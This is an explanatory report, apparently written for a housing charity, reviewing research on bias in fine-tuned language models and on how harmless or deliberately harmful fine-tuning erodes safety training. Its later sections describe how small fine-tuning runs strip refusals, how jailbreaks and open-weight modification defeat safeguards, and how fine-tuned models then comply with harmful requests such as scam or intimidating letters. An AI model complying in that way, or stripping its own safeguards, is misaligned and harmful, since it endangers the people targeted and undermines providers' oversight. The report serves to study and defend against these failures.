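Das, Guha and Semaan (2025), in *How do datasets, developers, and models affect biases in a low-resourced language?*, ran a much larger crossed experiment on a task close to the charity's. They found 19 public datasets that label Bengali text as positive or negative, with an average of 16,415 examples each, and fine-tuned two starting models separately on each dataset, producing 38 models. The starting models were mBERT, pretrained on 104 languages, and BanglaBERT, which specialises in Bengali.

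To test them, the researchers used pairs of sentences that differed only in the identity they expressed. Some pairs named a group directly, including more than 25,000 for gender alone. Others signaled identity through vocabulary. Bangladeshis usually call water *pani* and Indian Bengalis usually call it *jol*, so the sentence "Water is an important element of the environment" has two versions. One model scored the *pani* version 0.98, which is strongly positive, and the *jol* version 0.11.

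Of the 38 models, 23 (61%) gave consistently higher scores to male identities and nine (24%) to female ones, while six scored neither consistently higher. For religion, 61% of the models scored Muslim identities higher and 24% Hindu ones. For nationality, 50% scored Bangladeshi identities higher and 26% Indian ones. These percentages don't measure the size of the differences, and with thousands of test pairs, even a tiny average difference can be statistically significant. When Das and colleagues compared positive and negative labels instead of scores, they found a gender bias in only nine of the 38 models, so many of the score differences were probably too small to change the label often.

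Because both starting models went through all 19 datasets, the published results also show how often the direction of the tilt depended on the starting model:

| Identity | Same direction in both models | Opposite directions | No consistent tilt in at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 9 datasets | 4 | 6 |
| Religion | 9 | 4 | 6 |
| Nationality | 7 | 4 | 8 |

For about half the datasets, the tilt pointed the same way with both models, which suggests that it came from the data or from something the models share. For four datasets in each row, changing the starting model reversed the tilt. Some of these reversals may be due to chance, since each combination of model and dataset was trained only once. Consistent tilts were also less common with BanglaBERT, which produced none in 15 of 57 cases across the three kinds of identity, compared with six for mBERT.

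The audit can't show which of these biases were inherited and which were introduced by fine-tuning. Neither starting model could label sentiment before fine-tuning, so there was no earlier gap to compare with.

Das and colleagues also asked whether the tilts reflected the backgrounds of the datasets' developers. Developers of 12 of the 19 datasets answered a survey, and most were male, Muslim and Bangladeshi. The researchers found no significant link between the developers' gender, religion or nationality and the direction in which the models tilted. The p-values, which give the chance of seeing a pattern at least this strong if there were no link, were 0.77, 0.27 and 1.0.

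This null result is weak evidence that no link exists. Suppose men had built nine of the 12 datasets and women three, and that male identities scored higher in 70% of the models from the men's datasets and 40% of those from the women's. With 24 models, a test at the usual 5% level would detect that difference at most about a quarter of the time. The real sample had similarly little variety.

It is weaker still as evidence about developers' judgement. The survey recorded developers' gender, religion and nationality, but two people who share all three can collect text from different places and give their labellers different instructions. The survey also covered only the people who made the datasets. Das and colleagues did all the fine-tuning themselves, with the same settings each time, so the audit did not test whether the background or skill of the person doing the fine-tuning matters. The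 reversals suggest that at least that person's choice of model does, because picking mBERT instead of BanglaBERT would sometimes have produced the opposite bias.

### The bias transfer hypothesis

If fine-tuned models inherit most of their bias from the starting model, providers could reduce it for everyone by correcting that model. This depends on whether social biases acquired in pretraining carry over into harmful behaviour on specific tasks after fine-tuning, which Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) call the bias transfer hypothesis in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*. They tested it on RoBERTa, a 2019 model, with two tasks, identifying a person's occupation from an online biography and detecting toxic comments.

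For the first task, the researchers used more than 400,000 biographies with the pronouns removed. The classifier still recognised surgeons 1.3 times as often when the original text had used "he" as when it had used "she", presumably because other words revealed the gender. The researchers then reduced the starting model's association between pronouns and occupations with a debiasing method, but the gap for surgeons after fine-tuning stayed about the same. Even when they replaced all the pretrained weights with random numbers, the pattern of gaps across occupations hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.93 with the normal model's pattern.

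The fine-tuning data explained much more of the classifier's bias than the starting model's bias did. In a statistical comparison across occupations, a 10% rise in the share of biographies that used "she" was associated with a 6.5% rise in the rate at which the classifier recognised women relative to men. A large cut in the starting model's bias was associated with only a 0.5% change in that relative rate.

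Steed and colleagues removed biographies until each occupation had equal numbers of men and women, but the gaps barely changed. They point out that balancing the counts does not change the wording of the remaining biographies. Similar changes to the data sometimes worked on models without pretraining but not on pretrained ones, so the starting model still mattered, if only because it made the bias harder to remove.

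The charity should be cautious about applying this result. A model fine-tuned on hundreds of thousands of examples can learn a task and its biases from that data alone, but one fine-tuned on 3,000 has to rely more on what it learned in pretraining, and probably inherits more bias from it as well.

There is also evidence that corrections to a starting model can survive fine-tuning. *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) tested a two-step method in which one developer fine-tunes a model to reduce bias on a related task, and another then fine-tunes it for a new task without trying to reduce bias. Steed and colleagues describe the paper as showing that the first step can help reduce bias in the later task. Their own study corrected the model differently, by subtracting a gender direction from its internal representation of words, while the two-step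 method trained the whole model on a task similar to the final one.

*Bias after Prompting* (Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) disputes the conclusion that a starting model's bias doesn't matter. The researchers studied larger and more recent models from the Llama, Mistral and Falcon families, and adapted them by prompting, without changing any weights. They tested which of two people in a sentence a model takes a pronoun to refer to, for example a stereotypically male worker or a stereotypically female one. Each model's biases across 40 occupations were almost the same with and without a task prompt, with correlations of at least 0.94. This matters for developers who prompt a model instead of fine-tuning it, but it can't refute a result about fine-tuning, because it is less surprising for biases to persist when the weights don't change.

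In the part of their study that concerns fine-tuning, Sivakumar and colleagues compared the pretrained and instruction-trained versions of a Mistral and a Falcon model. The two versions' gaps across occupations had a correlation of 0.99 for Mistral and 0.98 for Falcon. A high correlation means that the occupations kept their order, but the correlation would be a perfect 1 even if training had halved every gap. Mistral's average bias fell from 41% to 34%, and Falcon's from 31% to 29%. The researchers make no claim about causes.

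Together, these results support a limited form of the hypothesis. General instruction training leaves most of a model's stereotypes in place, perhaps slightly weaker. A large dataset for one narrow task can override them, but then the model learns whatever bias that dataset contains.

### Whose judgement the labels carry

A fine-tuned model can exaggerate its labellers' unfair habits as well as learn them. Suppose caseworkers marked 60% of complaints about damp "urgent" when the tenant was a fluent writer and 40% when the tenant was not, although the complaints were equally serious. For a group in which a share q of the labels is "urgent", the average loss is

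−q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p)

where p is the probability that the model gives to "urgent". This is lowest when p equals q, so training pushes the model towards 0.6 for one group and 0.4 for the other. If the charity's software then picks the more probable label, it marks every complaint from the first group urgent and none from the second. A 20-point gap in the labels has become a 100-point gap in the output.

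Real messages differ in many other ways, so the effect would be smaller, but fine-tuning can still make the model more biased than the caseworkers were. The charity can avoid much of this bias by using the probabilities directly. If it treated anything above 0.3 as urgent, all of these complaints would get the same label.

Labellers also introduce patterns that have nothing to do with social groups. These patterns, called annotator artefacts, come from the habits of the person who wrote or labelled an example. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (2019) investigated them in language-understanding datasets whose examples come from hired annotators. If one caseworker handles most of the evening messages and marks nearly everything urgent, a model may learn that messages beginning "Good evening" are urgent. This would raise its score on a test set from the same caseworkers. The charity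 can check for the problem by training on all but one caseworker's labels and testing on that person's. A sharp drop in accuracy would suggest that the model has learned individual habits, or that the caseworkers disagree about what "urgent" means.

In preference training the labels are rankings, so the values of the people who rank answers can influence the opinions a model expresses. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compared models' answers to opinion-poll questions with those of 60 demographic groups in the United States. It confirmed earlier reports that some models trained on human feedback leaned to the left, and found that the answers matched the views of widowed people and people over 65 especially poorly. Asking a model to answer as a member of a group did not remove the mismatch. The models date from early 2023 or before, and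 the comparison alone can't separate the effect of the rankings from that of the other training.

*Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether fine-tuning could correct such mismatches. It measured how far models' answers were from human ones for 63 personas, then trained two models with LoRA on the five personas that each had matched worst. For Bielik-11B, the distance shrank for all five, by 17% on average. For Qwen3-4B, it grew for four of the five, and the average rose by 14%, though not statistically significantly. The smaller model may have had too little capacity, but the two differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't show why their results differed.

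### Fine-tuning that reduces bias

Bielik's improvement supports a common reply to worries about fine-tuning, that it can also remove bias. The most useful evidence for the charity comes from Marcuzzi and colleagues, who studied what happens when users make mistakes in English. They added the errors that learners most often make, in prepositions, verbs, articles and spelling, to standard bias tests.

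One test uses sentences in which a pronoun refers to a worker, and measures how much more accurate a model is when the worker's gender fits the stereotype. When about 20% of words contained errors, the top of the usual range for learners, this gap grew by 3 to 4 points in the five models tested. The errors made all the sentences harder to understand, but accuracy fell most where the right answer contradicted a stereotype. The models' written reasoning fitted this pattern. For example, when the errors obscured the grammar, one model justified its answer by the gender it associated with each job.

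Marcuzzi and colleagues then fine-tuned a Llama model on a separate set of pronoun puzzles, from which they had removed every gendered word. They trained one version on clean puzzles and another on puzzles with errors, using the same answers for both. The second version's bias no longer rose with the number of errors on a question-answering test, and rose less on the pronoun test. Training on clean puzzles did not have this effect. The researchers tried the method on only one model, with artificial errors, and it reduced the extra bias that errors cause but did not remove the bias already present on clean text. But the charity could easily copy it by duplicating some of its training messages, adding typical learners' mistakes and keeping the caseworkers' original labels.

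Reductions of this kind don't always extend to other uses of the same model. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) tested whether models attribute different traits to writers of different dialects. Fine-tuning reduced the overall bias when a model judged one text at a time. When the model compared two texts, the same fine-tuning narrowed the gap for some traits, such as determination and aggression, and widened it for others, such as intelligence, politeness and laziness. Prompts that asked for fair treatment sometimes worked better than fine-tuning, but their effect varied more with the wording. If the charity tests its model on single messages and later uses it to rank the day's queue by comparing messages, the charity will need to test for bias again.

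## How harmless fine-tuning weakens safety training

Suppose the charity also wants its model to draft replies, so it fine-tunes the provider's assistant on 2,000 replies that caseworkers have written. The replies are about boilers, forms and repayment plans, and nothing in them is harmful. Then a tenant asks for a letter that will frighten a neighbour into moving out. The fine-tuned model might write it, although the original assistant would have refused and nobody at the charity wanted this change.

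In harmless fine-tuning, the data has no harmful content and the developer has no harmful aim. Its effect on safety training ranges from none to severe, and researchers disagree about the cause.

### The 2023 experiment

Qi and colleagues gave the best-known early demonstration that harmless fine-tuning can weaken safety training. They collected 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 kinds of use that Meta and OpenAI prohibited, such as malware, fraud and tailored financial advice. They put the requests to each model before and after fine-tuning, and GPT-4 scored every answer from 1 to 5, using the companies' usage policies and a written scale. The harmfulness rate is the share of answers that scored 5, the most harmful.

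The training data was ordinary. Besides the AI-generated Alpaca set, the team used Dolly, a similar set that people wrote, and LLaVA-Instruct, which contains questions about pictures. They made one pass over each:

| Starting model | Training data | Harmfulness rate before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
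| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

For Llama and Alpaca, that is a rise from 1 to 53 of the 330 requests. The same model has different rates before training because each dataset came with its own standing instruction to the model. The team used each dataset's instruction both before and after training, so it can't explain the rise.

The training settings affected how harmful the model became. For Llama, the team followed Meta's recommended recipe, with a learning rate of 0.00002 and a batch size of 128 (the number of examples averaged in each update). When they raised the learning rate to 0.00005 and cut the batch size to 64, 32 or 16, the model generally became more harmful. Extra passes over the data did not reliably make the model worse.

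Qi and colleagues also found that, in both models and with every harmless dataset, refusals weakened more for malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning than for other categories. A charity that tested its model only for violent text could miss that the model would now write a scam letter.

### How much the effect varies

Both of those models are now old, and later studies have found everything from a large loss of safety to a small gain. Two medical models show a clear loss. *JMedEthicBench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) used 2,345 three-turn conversations in Japanese that build up to a request violating medical ethics. Two AI judges scored each answer from 1 (most harmful) to 10 (safest). Qwen3-8B averaged 5.60, while II-Medical-8B, which its developers fine-tuned from Qwen3-8B, averaged 4.50. For the 32-billion-weight pair, the score fell from 6.40 to 4.85. The models in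 each pair are the same size, so size can't explain either drop, but the comparison doesn't show which part of the medical training was responsible.

Nakao and Takemoto (2026), in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, compared 14 medical models with their general-purpose counterparts. They gave each model harmful instructions for a simulated hospital robot, such as to ignore an emergency alarm, and found no significant overall safety benefit from medical training. So developers can't assume that training a model on medical material will make it more careful with patients.

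In other cases, fine-tuning has weakened safety training only slightly. Paramkusham (2026), in *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models*, fine-tuned three models with fewer than 3 billion weights each on healthcare, legal and financial data. For the models with safety training, the share of 200 harmful requests answered rose by an average of 3.3 percentage points. The largest rise was 10.3 points, for a Google model fine-tuned on healthcare data.

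The effect can also depend on language. In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to write 1,000 harmless examples in English, then translated them into eight other languages. They used LoRA to fine-tune six small models from Google, Meta and Alibaba, and evaluated 357 models in all, including the starting models and versions trained with different seeds and settings. They tested the models on SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 harmful requests, in English and in the language of the training data.

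Google's Gemma-3-4B complied with harmful requests barely more or less often after the team trained and tested it in English. When the team did both in Portuguese, using the same examples, it complied with four times as many harmful requests as before. If the charity tested its drafting model only in English, it would learn little about what the model writes to Portuguese-speaking tenants.

Alibaba's smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, instead complied with fewer harmful requests after training in every language except Chinese. It also complied with fewer harmless ones, so it may simply have become a worse model. Across the six models, changes in safety had no consistent relationship with changes in general knowledge, so a good score on the task doesn't guarantee that a model still refuses harmful requests.

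The largest losses come from Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, who reused the requests that Qi and colleagues had collected. They began with two finished assistants, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B. They also made two further versions of each by adding safety training of their own, with either 256 examples or about 10,000. Then they fine-tuned all six on Alpaca examples. The table shows the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests that got an answer the judge considered unsafe. (The name is standard, although harmless fine-tuning involves no attacker.)

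| Starting model | Before | Full fine-tuning, 100 examples | LoRA, 100 examples | LoRA, 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, Meta's version | 6.2% | 75.4% | 2.4% | 44.8% |
| Llama + 256 safety examples | 0% | 85.7% | 24.5% | 58.8% |
| Llama + 10,000 safety examples | 0% | 59.6% | 11.0% | 31.2% |
| Qwen, Alibaba's version | 7.3% | 63.6% | 4.5% | 9.1% |
| Qwen + 256 safety examples | 0% | 72.4% | 0.1% | 21.2% |
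| Qwen + 10,000 safety examples | 0% | 67.5% | 2.5% | 16.7% |

The highest figure, 85.7%, is for a model to which the researchers had added their own safety training. The 256 examples they added made Llama look perfectly safe before fine-tuning, but afterwards it was less safe than Meta's version in every column. A perfect score before fine-tuning is therefore poor evidence that a model's refusals will last.

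### Forgetting

One explanation is that the model forgets its safety training, much as the Greek model largely lost its ability to reason in English on request. The training loss covers only the new examples, so it doesn't correct an update that makes refusals less likely. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) treats the problem as forgetting, and reports that Llama 2 and Mistral models answered harmful requests more often after fine-tuning on school maths, sentiment labelling or code.

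A related idea, called "elasticity", is that pretraining data so outweighs safety data that further training quickly pulls a model back towards its earlier behaviour. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes this idea in its review of explanations.

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, tested whether the damage comes from new content or from the process of fine-tuning. They had a small Llama model write its own answers to the questions in Dolly and Alpaca, then fine-tuned it on those answers. The resulting model was much less harmful than the one fine-tuned the same way on the original answers.

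There is a mathematical reason to expect this. If a model's answers y to a prompt x are drawn in proportion to its own probabilities, the average gradient at the start of training is

Σ P(y | x) ∇ log P(y | x) = ∇ Σ P(y | x) = ∇ 1 = 0

where the sums run over all possible answers. The updates therefore tend to cancel out. Answers that the model would rarely have written produce updates that add up instead. The charity's replies may carry more risk if the caseworkers' style is very different from the assistant's.

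The evidence suggests that fine-tuning does not make a model forget in the sense of losing what it needs to refuse. A few safety examples can bring refusals back, which would be surprising if the model had to learn from scratch what is harmful. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning* reports that fine-tuning preserves the overall shape of the relationship between a model's weights and its loss on harmful content. This suggests that the safety behaviour has shifted within the model rather than disappeared.

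### The first words of an answer

Another explanation in the review by Wang and colleagues is that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of an answer. The rest of the answer follows naturally from that opening, such as a refusal after "I'm sorry, but" or a letter after "Here is a letter".

Suppose a model opens with a refusal 98% of the time when it receives a harmful request. It gives a harmful answer after 1% of those openings and after 90% of the others. The chance of a harmful answer is 0.98 × 0.01 + 0.02 × 0.9, or 2.8%. If fine-tuning reduces the share of refusal openings to 50% and changes nothing else, the chance rises to 45.5%.

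Harmless data could easily weaken safety training. The versions of Alpaca and Dolly that Qi and colleagues used leave out safety-related questions, so nearly every example shows the model answering a request directly. The charity's 2,000 replies would also show this pattern, since caseworkers rarely refuse to answer routine questions, such as one about a boiler.

Guo and colleagues took two of the Llama models that had lost their refusals after 100 examples and made them start every answer with an apology, without changing any weights. The attack success rate fell from 59.6% to 2.1% in the model with 10,000 extra safety examples, and from 85.7% to 34.9% in the one with 256. The opening words clearly matter a great deal, but the second model still gave a harmful answer to about a third of the requests after apologizing. Fine-tuning must have changed its later words too, or its safety training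 had never covered them properly.

### Conflicting gradients

Some harmless examples may do more damage than others. Let s be the gradient of the loss on refusals and g the gradient of the loss on one harmless example. An update of −ηg changes the loss on refusals by approximately

−η (g · s)

The update makes refusals slightly more likely when the two gradients point in similar directions (g · s is positive) and less likely when they point in opposing directions (g · s is negative). If a few examples with strongly opposing gradients caused most of the damage, a developer could prevent it by removing those examples.

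Guo and colleagues tested this idea by training the three Llama models on the 100 Alpaca examples with the least conflict. They ranked the examples in two ways, which gave six comparisons with randomly chosen examples. The low-conflict examples did less damage in five comparisons and more in the sixth. For Meta's own version, choosing examples by one of the rankings lowered the attack success rate from 76.2% to 52.7%. The rate was at least 52% in every comparison, so conflict affects how bad the damage is but isn't necessary for it.

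Wang and colleagues tracked the weights throughout training instead of comparing only the start and the end. They first identified a "danger direction", the direction in which the weights move when a model trains on harmful examples. When they then fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 examples from Dolly, the weights drifted steadily in that direction. The model's safety score fell only from about 5 to 4 during most of the drift, then dropped below 1 even though the drift had slowed.

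The weights hardly moved along the "safety direction", which the team had found by giving the model extra safety training. So harmless fine-tuning did not simply undo safety training. Dolly and the harmful examples both teach a model to answer every request directly, which may be why they move the weights in a similar direction.

This slow start and sudden collapse fit the idea of a safety basin, a region around the starting weights within which the model keeps refusing harmful requests. *AsFT* describes the basin as narrow. Changes along the line between a model's weights before and after safety training preserved safety, while changes at right angles to that line quickly reduced it. *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* found that three common methods of safety training make minimal changes to the weights in one type of layer, which may partly explain why a small amount of later training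 can matter so much.

### Disrupted output routing

Guo and colleagues favour a different explanation, in which the fine-tuned model still detects a harmful request internally but its last layers no longer turn that detection into a refusal. Laubrock's finding about German texts was similar. Training changed the models' answers but barely changed their internal representation of the texts.

Part of their evidence comes from a Fisher matrix, which measures how sensitive a model's answers are to small changes in its weights. For each of N test examples, they calculated the gradient gᵢ of the log-probability of the right answer. The matrix is the average

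F = (1/N) Σ gᵢ gᵢᵀ

For any direction v of length 1, vᵀFv is the average of (gᵢ · v)², the squared rate at which the log-probability changes as the weights move along v.

If a model has two weights, and the gradients for two test examples are (3, 1) and (3, −1), then F has 9 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Moving the first weight by 0.1 changes each example's log-probability by 0.3, while moving the second by 0.1 changes it by 0.1. The researchers call the largest eigenvalue of F sharpness. It is the squared sensitivity in the most sensitive direction, here 9.

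They calculated these matrices once with refusals as the right answers and once with correct answers to science questions. Before safety training, the most sensitive direction accounted for 49% of the measured total for refusals and 27% for science answers, so refusals depended on fewer directions. Safety training then reduced the sharpness for refusals about a hundredfold in most layers. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, it rose to 11.2 times its previous value in one matrix of the final layer, but kept falling in the middle layers. For science answers, it rose to only 1.2 times its previous value in the final layer. Because sharpness is a squared quantity, a small change to the weights in the worst direction now moved the log-probability of a refusal about 3.3 times as much as before fine-tuning, compared with 1.1 times for a science answer.

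The extra sharpness could be a result of less certain refusals, so it is weaker evidence about what caused them than it looks. When a model is almost certain to refuse, the gradient is close to zero because training has little left to improve. In a simple choice between refusing and complying, the gradient with respect to the refusal's score is 1 − p, where p is the probability of refusing. If p falls from 0.99 to 0.9, the gradient grows tenfold and its square a hundredfold, regardless of why p fell. The sharpness is more useful as a clue to where in the model the change happened.

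The researchers also looked directly at the model's internal states. After fine-tuning, the signal for refusal words still grew through the later layers, but the signal for compliant words started growing earlier and ended up higher. Copying the final layer's state from the model before fine-tuning into the model after it restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusing, but a figure near 100% is expected because that state almost completely determines the next word. The results from earlier layers are more informative. Copying their states had a smaller effect, which suggests that the later layers were overriding them.

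The explanations are compatible. A model could keep its knowledge of what is harmful but lose the habit of opening with a refusal, because of changes mostly in its last layers. Several kinds of test provide good evidence that the knowledge survives. The claim that the fault begins in the final layers is based on evidence from two families of models with 7 or 8 billion weights.

### Whether poor settings are to blame

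In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) argue that poor training settings cause much of the damage. When they fine-tuned Llama 2 on Dolly with the original settings, 16.0% of attacks on the model succeeded. With a better choice of learning rate, batch size and number of passes through the data, 4.6% succeeded, and the model followed instructions about as well. They also used gradient accumulation, which adds up the gradients from several batches before each update and so works like a larger batch.

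The learning rate and batch size affect how far the weights can move during fine-tuning. With the optimiser that Qi and colleagues used, one update moves a weight by at most roughly the learning rate. A pass over 50,000 examples takes 391 updates with a batch size of 128 and 3,125 with a batch size of 16. If the learning rate also rises from 0.00002 to 0.00005, a weight can move about 20 times as far in one pass. Kim and colleagues suggest that large, noisy updates push a model out of its safety basin, the region of weight values in which it stays safe.

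Guo and colleagues' results partly support this objection. They ran full fine-tuning for five passes over the data at the higher of those two learning rates. After fine-tuning on only 100 examples, Meta's Llama fell from 68.6% to 55.0% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. After 5,000 examples it scored 28.0%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. A developer who checked would have discarded that model, so the most alarming figures in the table come from models that had lost general ability as well as their refusals.

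The LoRA results are closer to what a small organisation would get. After fine-tuning on 100 examples, Meta's Llama gave fewer unsafe answers than before. With 5,000 examples, the attack success rate reached 44.8%, but the MMLU score was still 65.3%, so a developer who checked only the usual measures of quality would not have noticed the loss of safety. A lower learning rate or fewer passes through the data might have prevented it, but the researchers did not search for the safest LoRA settings.

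How much fine-tuning weakens safety training also depends on the data. When Kim and colleagues fine-tuned on ORCA, another harmless set of instructions, the attack success rate was 0% with 15,000 examples and 0.19% with 50,000, compared with 16.0% for Dolly and 18.5% for Alpaca. ORCA was more similar to safety data, but the similarity was so slight that they doubted it could be the full explanation. OpenAI's models wrote ORCA's long, explanatory answers, which may have been closer to how Llama already answered. That would fit the experiment in which a model trained on its own answers.

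In contrast, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* that the trade-off is inherent. Their mathematical analysis relates the loss of safety to how similar the datasets are, how much their contexts overlap and the shape of the loss function around the safety-trained weights. If the best weights for the new task are not the best weights for refusing, no setting can reach both. But ordinary fine-tuning may be far from this theoretical limit, and the drop from 16.0% to 4.6% suggests that it was in at least one case.

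Better settings can probably prevent much of the damage, and sometimes nearly all of it. The rest can't fairly be blamed on carelessness, because the 2023 experiment on Llama followed Meta's own recipe. The charity will try several learning rates anyway, so it can test refusals after each run and, among settings that produce equally good drafts, choose the one that keeps the most refusals.

### Safety scores that change between runs

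The charity needs a reliable safety score to choose between settings, but Fraser and colleagues found that such scores vary a good deal. They fine-tuned two small open-weight models on Dolly and Alpaca, using five random seeds for each combination, and tested them on the 440 requests in SORRY-Bench. In the most extreme case, a Llama model fine-tuned for four passes over Dolly complied with 73% of the requests when trained with one seed and 82% with another. Randomness in generating the 440 answers would typically spread five scores over no more than about 5 points, so the choice of seed probably mattered too.

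Every combination of model and data became substantially more harmful, so the direction of the effect was clearer than its size. The team used a moderate learning rate and batch size, so poor settings seem less likely to be the cause. However, the paper describes both starting models as instruction-tuned but links to versions without the "Instruct" label that Meta and Mistral use in the names of such models. If the team tested those versions, they had little safety training to lose.

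Fraser and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service, and the model became less harmful. The service's log mentioned a safety evaluation, so OpenAI probably added protections, which makes it impossible to tell what the fine-tuning alone did.

The model used to judge safety can cause more error than the random seed. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, fine-tuned four models on tasks that included multiple-choice science questions. Some of the models then replied to harmful requests with a single letter, as if answering a multiple-choice question. Llama Guard, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, labelled many of these replies unsafe, although they gave no harmful help.

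Simpler scoring methods fail in other ways. Paramkusham counted an answer as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "I can't". One Llama model used curly apostrophes, which the first version of the scoring software did not recognise, so it counted refusals containing them as compliance. This inflated the model's attack success rate several times over and made its safety appear to have collapsed. Kim and colleagues also matched refusal phrases to get their figures of 16.0% and 4.6%, though they used an AI judge as well.

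Even a correct judgement that a model complied may not show how harmful its response was. In one test by Fraser and colleagues, asked for insults to use at a family dinner, a Llama model produced a gloomy remark about the economy, while a Mistral model supplied a list of abusive names. The judge counted both responses as compliance.

Studies also disagree about how the number of passes over the training data affects safety. Fraser and colleagues found that harmfulness stayed high or kept rising with more passes. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that safety usually fell in the first two passes and then recovered. By the fifth pass, their two larger models were about as safe as at the start, one smaller model was safer, and only the smallest was more harmful on average. Their conclusions also changed with the set of harmful requests and the judge, so differences in measurement may explain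 part of the disagreement.

The charity's labelling model will probably answer almost any request with "routine". That answer wouldn't help someone write a threatening letter, but an automated judge might still mark it as unsafe. The drafting model needs a more careful test. The charity could put the same harmful requests to the starting model and to three versions trained with different seeds, in each language its tenants use. A caseworker could then read every answer the judge marks as unsafe and a sample of the rest.

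## Deliberate removal of safety training

People can also use fine-tuning to remove a model's safety training deliberately. Nobody can stop someone who has downloaded a model's weights from doing this. Researchers at the University of Waterloo and FAR.AI, a non-profit, tested 21 popular open-weight models and found that they could defeat the safeguards of every one, according to the university's *Tests raise fears open AI models could be ‘used at scale’* (2026). With a fine-tuning service, whether the removal succeeds depends on the provider's checks. Removing refusals adds no knowledge, so the danger of the altered model depends mostly on what it had already learned.

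### The 2023 result

Qi and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat on small sets of explicitly harmful examples. They then tested the models on 330 harmful requests that were not in the training data. Training on ten examples raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 1.8% to 88.8% and cost less than $0.20 through OpenAI's service. For Llama, 100 examples raised the rate from 0.3% to 80.0%. A full pass over the harmless Alpaca data had raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate only to 31.8%.

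The providers had used thousands or even millions of examples to train these models to refuse harmful requests, but far fewer were enough to undo that training. This fits the evidence that safety training mostly changes how a model responds to such requests and leaves the information it has learned in place.

As far as the researchers could tell, their training data did not trigger any of OpenAI's checks. They got similar results with examples that contained nothing overtly harmful, so screening uploads for harmful text would not have been enough. They told OpenAI about their findings before publishing.

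These figures describe two models from 2023 and one service as it was then. OpenAI has probably added protections since, but Fraser and colleagues' test of GPT-4o-mini used harmless data, so it doesn't show how well those protections would work against someone trying to get round them.

### Willingness, ability and harm

A harmfulness rate of 88.8% mainly measures a model's willingness to answer, not its ability to answer correctly or the harm done when someone acts on the answer. Hadley (2026) makes a similar distinction in *Guardrails Under Test* between how much help a model could give a terrorist, which is limited by its capability, and how much of that help it gives, which depends on its safeguards and disposition.

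Suppose two models each refuse 98 of 100 requests for dangerous technical instructions, until someone removes their refusals. One never learned the material and the other knows it well. These figures are invented:

| | Never learned the material | Knows it well |
|---|---|---|
| Requests answered before removal | 2 | 2 |
| Requests answered after removal | 98 | 98 |
| Share of answers that are correct | 5% | 70% |
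| Correct answers before removal | 0.1 | 1.4 |
| Correct answers after removal | 4.9 | 68.6 |

Removing safety training made both models comply 49 times as often, and a judge that measures only compliance scores both at 98%. But the second model gives 14 times as many correct answers, so only that model became much use to a criminal.

Qi and colleagues used GPT-4 to judge whether each answer broke the usage policy, but nobody tested whether the answers worked. Instructions with a mistake halfway through can read just as well as correct ones, and they break the policy just as clearly. Longer procedures are also more likely to contain a mistake. If a model gets each step of a 20-step procedure right 95% of the time, only 36% of its answers will be right throughout, and a novice may not be able to tell which.

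*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, states that its biology safeguards test measures compliance and detail but not accuracy. For cyberattack requests, CAISI also checked how many relevant keywords each response contained, since a model can respond without giving any useful information. The most effective jailbreak (a prompt written to get round refusals) tended to make GLM-5.2's answers less detailed.

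The distinction between refusing to help and being unable to help matters less for requests that need no special knowledge. Any fluent model can write a letter that frightens a neighbour into moving out, so safety training is nearly all that prevents it from doing so. A model trained without any dangerous biology could still write thousands of scam messages a day.

### OpenAI's worst-case test

Most providers used to judge the risk of an open-weight release by how often the model refused harmful requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) point out that this tests only the released version, which a determined attacker will modify. They tried to make the most dangerous version they could of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b before its release in August 2025.

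The researchers imagined an attacker who had technical expertise and perhaps millions of dollars' worth of computing time but could not build such a model from scratch. They first trained the model until it refused almost no unsafe requests, and it kept its general ability on benchmarks such as GPQA, a set of hard science questions. They then trained it further to raise its ability in biology and cybersecurity. They did not release the altered models.

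Refusals can hide a model's ability. On one biology test that asks for long written answers, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the altered model scored above the human experts. Across the biology tests, the altered model improved partly because it answered at all and partly because of the extra training. A provider that had tested only the released version might have concluded that the model lacked the knowledge being tested.

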